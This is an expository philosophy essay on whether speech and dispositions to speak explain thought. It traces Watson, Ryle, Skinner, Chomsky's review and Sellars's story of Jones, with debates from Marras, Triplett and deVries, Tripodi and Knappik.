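# Verbal behaviourism and theoretical mentalism: can speech and dispositions to speak explain thought?

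## The question and the concepts it needs

Verbal behaviourism and theoretical mentalism are two philosophical accounts of what it is to think something. Both come from the work of the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89), and both start from speech to understand thought. They disagree about what happens when someone thinks without speaking.

A woman looks at the sky, says nothing and picks up an umbrella on her way out. Most people would say that the thought "it will rain" occurred to her. That seems to explain why she took the umbrella, but it isn't obvious what they would be reporting, since she didn't speak and may not even have had the words running through her head.

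According to verbal behaviourism, thinking that it will rain is saying "it will rain" candidly, or having a short-term propensity to say it. On this view, the woman was about to speak, and something, perhaps only the habit of keeping quiet, stopped her. Theoretical mentalism holds that her thought was a real inner episode, distinct from any speech that might have expressed it. It also holds that people first posit such episodes to explain what others do, much as physicists posit particles, and conceive of them by analogy with speech.

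Sellars used verbal behaviourism as a deliberately simplified model, and theoretical mentalism was his considered view, so the dispute is partly about whether the two are compatible. The philosopher Ausonio Marras argued in papers from 1973 on that they are not. Rottschaefer defended both in *Verbal behaviorism and theoretical mentalism* (1983).

### Episodes and aboutness

A mental episode is a mental event that occurs at a particular time. The woman's thought about the rain occurred at, say, ten past eight. Her belief that umbrellas keep off rain has no such time of occurrence, since she has had it since childhood and has it even while she sleeps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* counts believings as mental episodes, alongside hopings and wishings, but the narrower sense is the relevant one here because the puzzle about the silent woman concerns an event.

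Episodes also differ from dispositions. To call a piece of wood inflammable is to say what it would do on a fire. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, the 1956 essay from which most of this debate descends, Sellars concedes to sceptics about inner events that it would be a mistake to think of inflammability as a hidden burning that the fire reveals. But it is no mistake to believe that the air around us, which looks still, is full of molecules in violent motion. Much of the argument over the umbrella is about which of these the thought resembles. It resembles the inflammability of the wood if it was a readiness to say "it will rain", and the motion of the molecules if theoretical mentalism is right. Even if it was a readiness, the verbal behaviourist can still give the thought a date, because a short-term readiness comes and goes.

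Sellars distinguishes the inner episodes of thought from verbal imagery and from sensations such as itches and tickles. People sometimes "hear themselves think", but in his view the thinking is neither the imagined sound of the words nor the spoken words, and someone can know what she is thinking without any imagery.

Thoughts have intentionality, the property of being about something, while itches and tables do not. The woman's thought is about rain even if none falls. Some philosophers have taken intentionality as a reason to believe in an immaterial mind, since nothing physical seemed able to have it. Sellars wanted an account that a scientist could accept, and he began from the fact that sentences are also about things. "'Es regnet' means it is raining" and "she is thinking that it is raining" have the same structure, with a clause that gives the content of a German sentence in the first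 and of a thought in the second. Semantic categories classify utterances by what they mean, refer to or imply, and Sellars proposed that talk about the content of thoughts is at bottom an extension of these categories. The parallel alone doesn't settle whether he was right, since sentences may be about rain only because they express thoughts about rain.

### What a behaviourist has to believe

"Behaviourism" names several doctrines, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as logically distinct. Logical behaviourism (the encyclopedia's preferred term is "analytical") is the view that we can define the meaning of mental terms through behaviour and dispositions to behave. Moore (2001), in *On Psychological Terms That Appeal to the Mental*, traces it to the logical positivists of the 1930s, who tied the meaning of a statement to the observations that would verify it. They wanted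 every psychological term to refer to something observers could check, whether public behaviour, a disposition to it, or a bodily state that goes with it. On such a view, "she thinks it will rain" means roughly that she would take an umbrella, bring in the washing, and say "yes" if asked whether rain was coming.

Stated that baldly, the thesis has the odd result that when we pity a man with a toothache, we pity him for putting his hand to his cheek. Moore raises this example and doubts whether anyone ever held so extreme a position. Other objections also apply to milder versions. The one Braddon-Mitchell (1998) finds most telling, in *Behaviourism, analytic*, concerns causation. We ordinarily suppose that a man's jealousy causes his jealous behaviour, but if his jealousy is his tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause the pattern, because nothing causes itself. Sellars worried instead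 that the definitions are circular. If we ask what makes a woman's taking her umbrella an intelligent act rather than a habit, the natural answer is that she thought it would rain, which uses the notion of thought that the definition was meant to replace.

Strictly speaking, verbal behaviourism avoids the causal objection, since a readiness to say "it will rain" is distinct from taking an umbrella. But one may still wonder why a readiness to speak should cause any action other than speech.

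Methodological behaviourism is the rule that psychologists should introduce their concepts on the basis of observable behaviour. It makes no claim about what our everyday mental words mean. Someone who follows it can agree that people have beliefs and doubts, and that introspection is often reliable, but she doesn't build her science out of the everyday vocabulary. Sellars insisted that introducing a concept on the basis of behaviour does not require defining it by behaviour. Many psychologists had held themselves to that stricter demand, which he thought needless, since neither physics nor chemistry defines its concepts by what observers can see. A methodological behaviourist may therefore posit inner episodes if they explain what people do. She need not say what they are in the brain, although physiologists may one day identify them with something there. Theoretical mentalism depends on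 this freedom. In the story that Sellars tells to support it, the man who first posits thoughts is a behaviourist in this sense.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who championed inner mental states, distinguished the two camps differently. In a 1968 passage that Moore quotes, he defines a behaviourist as anyone who holds that, as a necessary truth, each mental predicate that can figure in a psychological explanation is logically connected to at least one description of behaviour. A mentalist is anyone who denies that this is a necessary truth, so everyone is one or the other and no one is both.

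Sellars is hard to classify because a logical connection can be much looser than a definition. He posits inner episodes and denies that behaviour defines them, which sounds like mentalism. Yet he also writes that it belongs to "the very logic of these concepts" that overt behaviour is evidence for thoughts, which looks like behaviourism by Fodor's test. So the "mentalism" in "theoretical mentalism" should not be read in Fodor's sense, and the claim that Sellars was (or wasn't) a behaviourist means little unless we know whose definition is being used.

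### Pressure and molecules

In physics, "pressure", "volume" and "temperature" can serve as observational terms because a trained person with a gauge, a measuring rod and a thermometer can apply them immediately. Physicists introduced "molecule" as a theoretical term to explain what the instruments showed.

They showed that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. The measurements establish this regularity but do not explain it. According to the kinetic theory, a gas is a population of molecules, and its pressure comes from their impacts on the walls of the container. If the same molecules occupy half the space at the same average speed, twice as many strike each square centimetre of wall every second, so the pressure doubles. In symbols, pV = Nmv²/3, where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, m the mass of each and v² the average of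 their squared speeds. Constant temperature fixes v², so the right side stays the same and p must rise as V falls. In the general pattern Sellars describes, provisional bridges connect statements about gases with statements about molecules, and the theory explains an observed law by deriving its counterpart from a few assumptions about unobserved things.

Sellars adds that working scientists usually begin with a model rather than bare assumptions. The model is a familiar kind of object behaving in a familiar way, and it comes with a commentary that limits the analogy. Small moving balls are an obvious model for molecules, and Sellars uses speech as the model for thoughts.

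Wilfrid Sellars held that good reason to accept a theory is good reason to believe in the entities it posits. Many empiricists of the 1950s disagreed, and regarded theoretical entities as convenient fictions for organising observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* sets out his reply with the same example. The simple gas law fails at extreme temperatures and pressures. Van der Waals's later equation, framed with the molecular theory in mind, lets physicists see both why the simple law works as well as it does and why it fails where it does. Sellars concluded that we have reason to believe in a theory's entities because such a theory corrects the observed regularities as well as organising them.

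He also thought that the boundary between the two kinds of term moves. A physicist with enough training sees the track of an alpha particle in a cloud chamber as directly as a child sees a dog. Calling a term "theoretical" therefore describes how people come to apply it and doesn't imply that the thing it refers to is less real. Sellars needs this point to account for thoughts, because the woman with the umbrella can say that she is thinking about rain without working it out from the umbrella in her hand. He therefore calls it misleading to say outright that concepts of thinking are theoretical. They resemble theoretical concepts that have acquired a use in first-hand reports.

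Marras bases one of his two objections on the same distinction. Sellars models thoughts on meaningful speech, so the meaning of speech should be available before anyone posits thoughts. But Marras argued that, by Sellars's own method, semantic categories must themselves be theoretical. Rottschaefer replied that they can be observational.

### Which comes first?

People could measure the pressure of a gas without the concept of a molecule, and they needed some grasp of pressure to see what molecules were supposed to explain, so pressure comes first in the order of knowing. But molecules come first in the order of being, because their impacts produce the pressure.

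Sellars's position has the same structure, as Rosenthal (2025) explains in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*. Thoughts cause the utterances that express them, so thought comes first in the order of being. But people can understand what an utterance means before they have any idea of a thought behind it, and they arrive at the idea of thoughts by asking what causes utterances. Speech therefore comes first in the order of knowing. Rosenthal traces the distinction to Aristotle, who separated how things are in themselves from how they are best known to us, and he accuses the philosopher John Searle of confusing the two. On Rosenthal's reading, Searle argues that because speech needs thought behind it, we can understand meaning only through thought.

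The charge seems right about the inference, which would be a bad one in the case of gases, but it doesn't refute Searle's position. Searle grants that language is useful for teaching people about thought, but denies that this makes language the basis of the concept of thought. There is a real disagreement about whether Sellars's order of knowing is more than an order of teaching, and the comparison with gases can't settle it.

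### Three questions in one

"Can speech explain thought?" combines at least three questions. Do people learn the concept of thought from speech? Does thought depend on speech, so that a creature without language could not think? Is speech enough to explain thought, so that knowing everything a person says and is ready to say would leave nothing about her thinking unexplained?

Davies (1996), in *Language and Thought*, makes a similar division between three kinds of priority. Ontological priority concerns whether thought or language can exist without the other. Epistemological priority concerns whether we can find out about one without going through the other, for instance whether we can discover what someone believes without interpreting what she says. Analytical priority concerns which notion a philosopher can explain without relying on the other. For each kind, there are four possible answers: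 thought comes first, language comes first, each depends on the other, or neither does. Donald Davidson held that thought and language depend on each other in all three ways. Davies remarks that these positions go together naturally but that one could hold some without the rest. For example, even if thought and language could neither exist nor be discovered without each other, a philosopher might still be able to explain one notion without relying on the other.

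Sellars's questions can also be answered separately. Even if people get the concept of thought from speech, it doesn't follow that only speakers think, any more than the history of physics implies that there were no molecules before pressure gauges. A dog might have thoughts even if nobody could have formed the concept of a thought by studying dogs. And even if children become able to think only by learning to talk, which Sellars says his theory allows, a mature thinker might still have thoughts that no utterance or readiness to speak accounts for.

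If verbal behaviourism is taken literally, the answer to both questions is yes. If thinking simply is saying or being ready to say, then speech suffices, and thought also depends on speech, because a creature with no language is never ready to say anything. Taken as a model, verbal behaviourism commits Sellars only to the much weaker claim that the concept of thought comes from speech. Marras's other objection is that even this claim is too strong, because thought is primarily symbolic and overt speech cannot serve as the model for all of it. Rottschaefer accepted that thought is primarily symbolic but held that this does not refute theoretical mentalism.

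## Behaviourist accounts of thinking as speech, 1913 to 1959

John B. Watson, the American psychologist who launched behaviourism in 1913, wanted his colleagues to give up introspection and study what organisms do. Thinking was a difficulty for him because someone deep in thought may do nothing that an onlooker can see. Watson answered that people who are thinking are talking too faintly for anyone to hear.

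### Watson's silent speech

Critics such as Otis (1920) attacked the slogan that thought is "the action of language mechanisms". Watson (1920) partly retracted it in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms*. He wrote that he had exaggerated for the sake of beginners and really believed that a man "thinks with his whole body". He compared the larynx's role in thinking to the right arm's role in tennis. A player uses his whole body, but he would play like a novice if a few muscles in that arm were cut. On his view, deaf people who sign would think largely with their hands. Watson suggested binding a signer's arms and fingers and giving him an arithmetic problem, an experiment he believed nobody had tried.

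In Watson's account, speech becomes thought as its movements shrink. Small children talk their way through problems. Many adults only move their lips, and in most people even that movement disappears. Watson compared this to giving a man a large puzzle box and then a copy a tenth of the size. The man still turns and presses in much the same way, but no longer makes the big shoulder movements.

The process is trial and error at either size. To observe it, Watson asked people to think aloud. A colleague staying in his building was baffled by a curved nickel pan on an adjustable stand near the shower. He thought it might be an invalid's table, but it would never hold the dishes. He wondered whether the landlord was a failed inventor, or whether the pan was for weighing a baby, but there was no baby. On the third morning he saw that the curve would fit a neck, and concluded that the landlord's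 wife, a hairdresser, spread her customers' hair over the pan. He smiled, sighed and turned to something else. Watson compared this reaction to a rat's behaviour on finding the food in a maze.

This is good evidence about people who think aloud. For silent thinkers, Watson relied on what he called a "logical inference". If a man takes a trick cigarette case into an empty room and comes out half an hour later with it open and unmarked, we assume that he went on fiddling with it as he had when we were watching. If he sits still for an hour and then gives a full answer to a hard question, we should likewise assume that he was using words all along. This method is closer to theoretical mentalism than Watson's reputation suggests, but he took the model of speech literally. He thought the hidden process was speech, produced by the same muscles as speaking aloud, so instruments should be able to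 detect it.

Watson's colleague Karl Lashley recorded a subject's tongue movements while he whispered a sentence and again while he merely thought it. The two tracings had the same shape, though the second was smaller. When the subject did other work in between, however, the tracings no longer obviously matched. Watson replied that people can say or think the same word with many combinations of muscles. That may be true, but if quite different movements can go with the same thought, the movement doesn't seem to be what makes it that thought.

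Later instruments did detect activity in the speech muscles. Endicott (2024), in *Inner speech and the body error theory*, describes an experiment by McGuigan and Dollins on silent readers. Of the letters P and T, the lips were active only for P and the tongue only for T. The muscle activity therefore seems to correspond to the words being read. This might be because thinking consists in these movements, or because commands from the brain incidentally activate the muscles while the thinking goes on elsewhere.

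### The curare experiment

One way to test whether thinking requires muscle movement is to paralyse the muscles. The anaesthetist Scott Smith did this in 1946, out of medical concern rather than interest in Watson's theory. Curare, a plant poison that keeps nerves from activating muscles, had recently come into use in surgery, and some doctors believed that it also put patients to sleep. Smith feared that they were operating on people who were awake but unable to say so.

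Smith was the only subject. The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* gives the timetable. His colleagues began infusing purified curare at 2:11 in the afternoon. By 2:20 he could not speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers, and at 2:26 he was still signalling correct answers to questions. He then lost all voluntary movement and the ability to breathe. At 2:45 his colleagues put a tube down his throat, and six minutes later they started to reverse the paralysis. Afterwards Smith described the whole experience and said he had been awake throughout, able to think and to follow what the others were saying. He and his colleagues published the result in 1947.

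Psychologists have often cited this as the refutation of Watson. Endicott objects that nobody recorded Smith's speech muscles, and that animals under curare can still show faint electrical activity in muscles that look paralysed. He adds that nobody gave Smith a task that required silent words, so Smith may have been thinking without them. Endicott has a stake in this, because his own theory is that people's sense of tiny speech movements contributes to their experience of an inner voice. His point about the missing verbal task is a better defence of that theory than of Watson's. Watson was explaining thinking in general, so if Smith thought without silent speech, that would count against Watson's theory.

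The point about residual activity is fairer, and one man's self-report can't exclude it. Still, if thinking were weakened speech, we would expect it to falter as the muscles failed, and Smith noticed no faltering. Watson could also reply that we think with the whole body, and Smith's heart was still beating, but it is hard to see how a heartbeat could be a specific thought, such as that his colleagues should hurry up.

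The only evidence for the minutes of full paralysis is Smith's memory, and Watson distrusted evidence of that sort. A more recent case does not depend on memory. In *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the sessions of a man completely paralysed by motor neurone disease. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in areas of his brain that control movement. A computer turned the firing of the cells into a tone, and he learned to raise it for "yes" and lower it for "no" as a voice read out letters. He produced intelligible text on 44 of 107 days, including a request for changes to the spelling program. Some researchers had suspected that goal-directed thinking dies out in people who can no longer act and see the effects. Silvoni and colleagues concluded that this hypothesis needs reformulating, because the man had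 learned a new skill after he was completely paralysed.

These cases count heavily against the view that a thought is a movement of muscles, but much less against the view that it is a readiness to speak. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though the foam protects it, and a person whose muscles don't work may still be ready to speak. Verbal behaviourism can therefore treat curare, like the habit of keeping quiet, as something that prevents speech without removing the readiness to speak.

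### Ryle's dispositions

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected appeals to hidden processes, however small. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the official doctrine, which he nicknamed "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". According to this doctrine, everyone lives two histories at once, a public one in the body and a private one in the mind, and words such as "careful" or "witty" refer to episodes in the private one. Ryle argued that if this were true, teachers and magistrates could never be sure they had applied such words correctly. Yet they routinely apply them, usually get them right, and know how to correct their mistakes.

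Ryle diagnosed a category mistake, the error of putting a thing in the wrong logical class. A foreigner at his first cricket match sees who bowls, bats and keeps wicket, then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. But team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do these jobs, not an additional job. Ryle held the same about intelligence. A woman who plays chess intelligently need not first plan each move in her head and then, as a second act, make it with her hand.

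Ryle supported this with a regress argument. Suppose that an action is intelligent only because intelligent planning came before it. People can also plan well or badly, so the planning would need earlier intelligent planning, and so on without end. So there must be some intelligent act with no other act behind it. The argument seems sound, but it shows only that inner acts can't be what makes every action intelligent, not that there are no inner acts. Ryle's colleague J. L. Austin complained in a review that Ryle had talked himself into the stronger conclusion.

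In place of the hidden acts Ryle put dispositions, and complicated ones. Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, explains them through a man who learns that his account is overdrawn and concludes that the bank is storing a quantity of "anti-cash" with his name on it. Being overdrawn is nothing of the sort. It consists in what the bank will do if he writes a cheque, pays money in or goes to the cash machine, and so on through an indefinitely long list. Thinking that it will rain would similarly consist in what a person is ready to do, with no end to the list. Ryle knew better than to try to complete such lists for vanity or wit. Strictly, then, he did not offer the definitions that logical behaviourism calls for, though the label has stuck to him. (Sellars later imagined a whole community that had only Ryle's resources for describing one another.)

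### Skinner on private events and speech

B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist, wanted to find the causes of behaviour, a task Ryle left to others. In 1945 he broke with behaviourists who kept private events out of science. He held that a toothache or a silent remark is real, and that being inside the skin doesn't make it different in kind from events outside. But he rejected the habit of inventing mental entities to explain behaviour. Private events raised a puzzle about language, because adults who teach a child to say "my tooth hurts" can't feel the child's toothache. Skinner proposed that the adults go by public signs, such as a swollen jaw or a hand pressed to the cheek, and that the child then comes to say the words in response to the pain.

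Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) extended to speech the methods he had worked out with animals. When a rat in a box presses a bar and receives a food pellet, it presses more often. The pellet is called a reinforcer because it strengthens the pressing. If pellets come only while a light is on, the rat learns to press only then, and the light becomes a stimulus that controls the response. Skinner held that speech is behaviour of this sort, except that other people deliver the reinforcement. He sorted utterances by what controls them and ignored what they express. A "mand", such as "Water!", depends on the speaker being deprived of something and gets somebody to supply it. A "tact", such as "It's raining", depends on the presence of some object or event.

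Thinking then needs no separate mechanism, because a speaker is also a listener and can react to her own words whether or not she says them aloud. Skinner described thinking as "behaving which automatically affects the behaver and is reinforcing because it does so". He doesn't mention the larynx here, so his account seems less vulnerable than Watson's to Smith's curare experiment. But that depends on what covert behaviour consists of. If it requires some slight movement, the experiment is a problem for Skinner too, and if brain activity is enough, it is unclear why anyone should call it behaviour.

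### Chomsky's review and the replies

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) criticises Skinner's use of "stimulus" and "response" to explain speech. The terms have a fairly clear meaning in the laboratory because Skinner applied them only where experiments showed a lawful relation between the two. Chomsky argues that, in this strict sense, they apply to hardly anything people say. If Skinner instead lets any event count as a stimulus and any utterance as a response, he has no evidence of laws, so the terms only sound scientific.

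Skinner gave the example of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", under the control of subtle properties of the picture. But she might have said that it clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low, and Skinner could only have attributed each remark to some other property of the picture. Chomsky pointed out that we find out what the stimulus was by hearing the response. The theory therefore predicts nothing, and it has moved the stimulus from the outside world into the speaker's head. Skinner also took proper names to be under the control of the person or thing named, but Chomsky had often said "Moscow" without ever having been stimulated by Moscow.

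The term "reinforcement" is even harder to carry over from the laboratory to speech. In Skinner's animal experiments, it refers to a food pellet that an experimenter can give or withhold, but in *Verbal Behavior* a writer can be reinforced by readers who may live centuries after him, and a child by hearing himself imitate an aeroplane. Chomsky argued that, when the term is used this way, "X is reinforced by Y" just means that X wants Y, likes it, or hopes for it. This brings back everyday mental vocabulary under a technical name and loses the differences between wanting, liking and hoping.

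Skinner identified our belief in what someone tells us with our tendency to act on it. In a footnote to his review, Chomsky objected that someone may firmly believe that many of Sophocles' plays are lost and have no tendency to act on it. Counting a tendency to answer questions in certain ways would make Skinner's definition circular, because the person must also be motivated to say what she believes. Any theory that identifies thinking with a readiness to speak candidly therefore has to explain candour without relying on what the speaker thinks or believes.

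Skinner did not reply. Much later, in a lecture reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's edition of *Verbal Behavior*, he admitted that he had probably been "shirking a responsibility" and thanked Kenneth MacCorquodale, who had published a rebuttal in 1970. MacCorquodale argued that the book was a hypothesis that principles established in the laboratory also govern speech. Scientists often extend laboratory principles to events they can't study there, he argued, and the lack of experiments on speech did not show that Skinner was wrong. Behaviour analysts, as psychologists in Skinner's tradition call themselves, also complained that Chomsky had confused Skinner's views with those of other behaviourists. The complaint had some merit, because Chomsky spent pages on evidence that animals learn without reducing a drive such as hunger, while noting in passing that Skinner rejected the drive-reduction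 account of reinforcement. Palmer (2006), in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, found serious misunderstandings of Skinner's science even in Chomsky's later remarks on the dispute.

None of this fully answers the objection about the painting. Calling Skinner's book a hypothesis helps only if someone can identify the controlling stimulus before the speaker responds. That is sometimes possible when a teacher or an experimenter sets the conditions. Chomsky himself mentions experiments in which people produced more plural nouns when the experimenter said "good" after each one, usually without noticing what was happening. *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* reports that Skinner's categories led to methods for teaching language to children with developmental delays, although they prompted far less basic research than his work with animals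 had. So reinforcement can change what people say, but that is far from explaining why a woman in a gallery says "Dutch", and even further from explaining why she thinks it and says nothing.

### What is the Thinker doing?

Ryle also had trouble explaining silent thought. Dennett illustrates the problem with Rodin's *The Thinker*. The man's posture fits many trains of thought, and a list of what he is ready to do doesn't identify which one he is having. Even a short-term readiness to speak is only a fact about what he would say, whereas his thinking seems to progress, with one step leading to the next.

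Ryle granted that the Thinker is probably talking to himself some of the time. He denied that all thinking is talking to oneself, and noticed that people sometimes talk to themselves as a substitute for thinking. He wrote many papers on the question and was satisfied with none of them. In 1971 he conceded that no account "of a Behaviorist coloration" would do, and added that no Cartesian one would either.

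Chomsky thought that predicting what a complex organism will do requires some knowledge of its internal structure, which may be inferred from its behaviour. That still leaves open what a thought is. It might be an inner counterpart of speech, as Sellars had proposed three years before Chomsky's review, or a sentence in a code that people have before they learn to talk, as Fodor would later argue. If the woman with the umbrella kept her tongue still at ten past eight, and something happened beyond her becoming ready to say "it will rain", the behaviourists had no account of it.

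## Sellars's story of Jones, 1956: thoughts as posits modelled on speech

Sellars gave his account of silent thought in three lectures at the University of London in 1956, published that year as "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". He presented it as a story about an imaginary people and a genius among them called Jones.

Sellars aimed the story at Descartes as well as at the behaviourists. In the tradition Descartes began, people know their own minds before, and better than, they know anything else. As *Wilfrid Sellars’s “Rylean Myth” or “Myth of Jones” Argument* explains, this requires that people can acquire the concept of a thought without relying on knowledge of other things. Descartes took such concepts to be innate, and the empiricists after him held that each of us abstracts them from our own experience. Sellars rejected both views as versions of what he called the Myth of the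 Given, the belief that we can know some things simply by having them before the mind, whatever else we know. To persuade people to give up that belief, he needed to explain how else they might have acquired the concept of a thought.

### A people without the concept of thought

Sellars called his imaginary people "our Rylean ancestors", after Gilbert Ryle. Their language is about public objects and events. It has the usual logical words and the subjunctive conditional, so they can talk about dispositions, such as what a man would do if it rained. They have thoughts, as we do, and these cause much of their behaviour, but they have no idea that this is happening. They describe one another only in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave, the terms to which Ryle limited himself.

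Sellars then gives the Ryleans two more resources. They can say what words mean, for instance that the German "rot" means red, and under what conditions a sentence is true. (The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm doubted that anyone could explain what speech means without bringing in thought, and Marras asked whether this semantic vocabulary isn't already theoretical.) They can also make up rough theories. If two kinds of berry look alike but only one makes people ill, a Rylean might guess that the harmful kind contains something nobody can see.

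Jones is puzzled that Ryleans act sensibly even when they are silent. They often think out loud as they act. A woman says "It will rain, so I'll need the umbrella", and takes it, and her neighbours can explain what she did by what she said. The next day she takes the umbrella without a word and acts just as sensibly. Jones suggests that something went on inside her on the silent day that explains her action, as her words had explained it the day before. He also supposes that her spoken words were the last stage of a process that began inside her. He calls these inner episodes thoughts, and describes them in the terms that the Ryleans already apply to sentences. For example, the woman's thought was about rain, and it implied that anyone without cover would get wet.

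Jones explains speech by positing thoughts that he has modelled on speech. Triplett and deVries (2006), in *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?*, a dialogue in which deVries defends Sellars and Triplett attacks him, agree that this isn't circular. Physicists can explain how billiard balls behave by positing tiny corpuscles that they picture as balls. The defence seems right as long as Jones is explaining what people do. If he were trying to explain how anything comes to be about anything, he would be assuming what he was trying to explain, because he copies the aboutness of thoughts from the aboutness of sentences.

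### What the comparison leaves out

Jones's model, like the physicists', comes with a commentary that limits the analogy. The woman has no hidden tongue wagging in her head, and her inner speech makes no sound. Jones keeps what a sentence means, what follows from it, and how saying it can guide what someone does next, but drops everything about how people produce and hear it.

Scott Smith's experience under curare was a problem for Watson, who had no such commentary, but not for Jones, who never supposed that any muscle moved. But Jones says much less than Watson did about what anyone should find on looking inside a person. Sellars admitted that Jones had only the germ of a theory, and left it to later scientists to discover what thoughts are made of. In a joke aimed at Ryle, he wrote that thoughts are "in" people as molecular impacts are "in" gases, and not as ghosts are in machines.

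All of Jones's evidence is behaviour, but he claims that something happened in the woman which explains what she did. He is therefore not a logical behaviourist, who would treat her thought as shorthand for what she did and would have done. Jones could describe all her behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the thought, and she might have had the same thought on a morning when she did nothing about it. Because he posits the thought as a cause of both her words and her actions, he doesn't have to explain how a mere readiness to speak could make her pick up an umbrella.

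Jones also avoids the circularity that worried Sellars, because he never tries to define thinking by behaviour. Tripodi (2011), in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, finds this circularity in Ryle's distinction between habits, which people acquire by drill, and intelligent capacities, which they acquire by training. Training engages the pupil's judgment, so he learns to do things "thinking what he is doing". Ryle therefore used the concept of thinking to say which dispositions are intelligent.

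### Learning to report a thought

At this stage the Ryleans know about thoughts only by inference. A pupil called Dick learns to infer what other people are thinking from their behaviour, and then does the same for himself. He notices that he has put on his boots and is hunting for the umbrella, and concludes that he must be thinking it will rain. People don't usually find out what they think this way, so Jones trains him further. Jones applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and Dick's behaviour strongly suggests that he is, and frowns when it suggests otherwise. In time Dick can say what he is thinking without observing his own behaviour, and the language of thoughts, as Sellars puts it, "has gained a reporting role".

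The thoughts themselves don't have to change for this to happen. Triplett and deVries compare Dick to a Renaissance astronomer who learns from Galileo how to infer that Jupiter has moons, and soon says he just sees them, though the moons haven't changed. *Self-Knowledge, Theoretical Knowledge and Science* treats self-knowledge as Sellars's illustration that being theoretical is only a matter of how people know a thing, but finds his argument for this rather obscure. Training Dick with applause might only make him quicker at reading his own behaviour, and the essay doesn't explain how he gets beyond that.

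Knappik, in *Sellars on Self-Knowledge*, fills the gap with an analogy from Sellars's letters to the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. Dick sometimes has a colony of viruses in his kidney, and trainers ask him to say every couple of minutes that he is in the infected state. They can tell from his symptoms whether he is, but they keep him from observing the symptoms himself. They reward him when he is right and give him a mild shock when he is wrong. Sellars supposes that for some states, though by no means all, Dick's words will come to match the facts. Since Dick couldn't observe his symptoms, the state must now be causing his words more directly. If thoughts are states of this kind, Dick can report them without inference. He can't report Jones's thoughts in the same way because the causal route runs only within one person.

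Dick need not say anything aloud. On Jones's theory, the words "I am thinking that it will rain" express a thought with the same content, so the training also gives Dick thoughts about his thoughts, which Sellars called meta-thoughts.

Knowledge takes more than a reliable habit, and Sellars used sight to explain the difference. A woman who says "Here is a red apple" doesn't infer that the apple is there, but in his view she has a right to say it only because she knows that the light is good and that her remarks about apples are reliable in good light. If challenged, she could argue that because she said it in good light, there is good reason to believe it. Dick can argue similarly that the thought that he is thinking about rain has just occurred to him and his reason is not badly impaired, so he is thinking about rain.

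For this, Dick has to know that such meta-thoughts normally occur to him only when they are true. Knappik finds no explicit account in Sellars of how he could know it, and constructs one from remarks in the letters. Rational people must be able to correct their own judgments, so they must know what those judgments are, including those that leave no trace in their behaviour. Reliable meta-thoughts are therefore part of being rational. This is a good reason to think that Dick needs a reliable link between his thoughts and his meta-thoughts, but a weaker reason for him to believe that he has one.

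### Could there be such people?

Sellars didn't have to show that any of this happened. Descartes's followers held that people can get the concept of a thought only from their own case, and one coherent alternative is enough to refute that claim. It is less clear how realistic the alternative must be. Sellars called his story science fiction, but at the end of the essay he invited readers to see Jones as mankind, halfway from the cave to the study. *Wilfrid Sellars’s “Rylean Myth” or “Myth of Jones” Argument* says the story needs "some empirical plausibility", while Tripodi thinks logical possibility is enough.

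Tripodi finds two behaviourist assumptions in Sellars, the first of which concerns how people learn to talk. Sellars took his account from Skinner. A small child says "orange" in front of something orange, an adult applauds, and after enough repetition the child says it regularly. Tripodi replies that learning words isn't so simple, citing the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argued in 2000 that learning even a simple word takes connected conceptual and social abilities, sometimes called a theory of mind. If so, nobody could have learned the Rylean language without some grasp of minds.

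Even so, Tripodi doesn't think this assumption ruins the story. Sellars begins with people who can already speak, and the story doesn't depend on how they learned. A child's grasp of minds is also tacit, and a Rylean could have the same grasp and still lack the concept of an inner episode, just as people follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. This is a good defence if the story need only be possible. The tacit knowledge is more of a problem if the story has to be plausible for human beings, because every Rylean toddler would already have been relying on something like what Jones discovered.

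Triplett's doubts in the dialogue are about adults. He grants that the story is consistent, but can't believe that people with a language as rich as the Ryleans' would have thoughts and sensations for generations without noticing them. He begins with hunger. (Sellars had a separate theory of sensations, in which Jones models them on physical objects instead of sentences.) DeVries answers that the Ryleans could say that someone was short of food, or was acting as if he were. Triplett points out that hunger often doesn't match lack of food. It fades in a long fast, and some drugs bring it on straight after a meal. A man kept at home by bad weather may also feel hungry for hours without doing anything about it. DeVries replies that we attend to the world through our sensations and have to learn to attend to the sensations themselves, as wine tasters and painters do.

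Triplett's example for thoughts is a Rylean hopelessly in love with a woman who has rejected him. Out of shame the man tells nobody and does nothing, but he spends weeks plotting how to meet her and holding conversations with her in his head. Triplett says the man would surely realise that all this was going on inside him. DeVries thinks the lover could describe it in terms of the world and his own dispositions. He could say that the woman draws him and the prospect of scorn drives him back, that he is ready to run to her one moment and not the next, and that at night it is "as if she is before me".

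Triplett objects that "as if" implies the man knows that she isn't there and that he isn't really speaking to her. If he understands these scenes as silent and private, he has already had Jones's idea, without needing Jones's genius. DeVries answers that smiths knew tempered steel was harder to break long before anyone knew what tempering did to its structure. The lover may likewise know how his dispositions have changed without having Jones's theory of what underlies them. He also needn't take the imagined conversations to be inner, since some peoples have taken dreams for journeys to other worlds. Triplett thinks that waking fantasies are harder to mistake for another world than dreams are, but he admits that this may be a failure of his own imagination, and calls the argument about thoughts a draw. He does not concede on hunger, because hunger isn't about anything that a Rylean could project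 onto the world.

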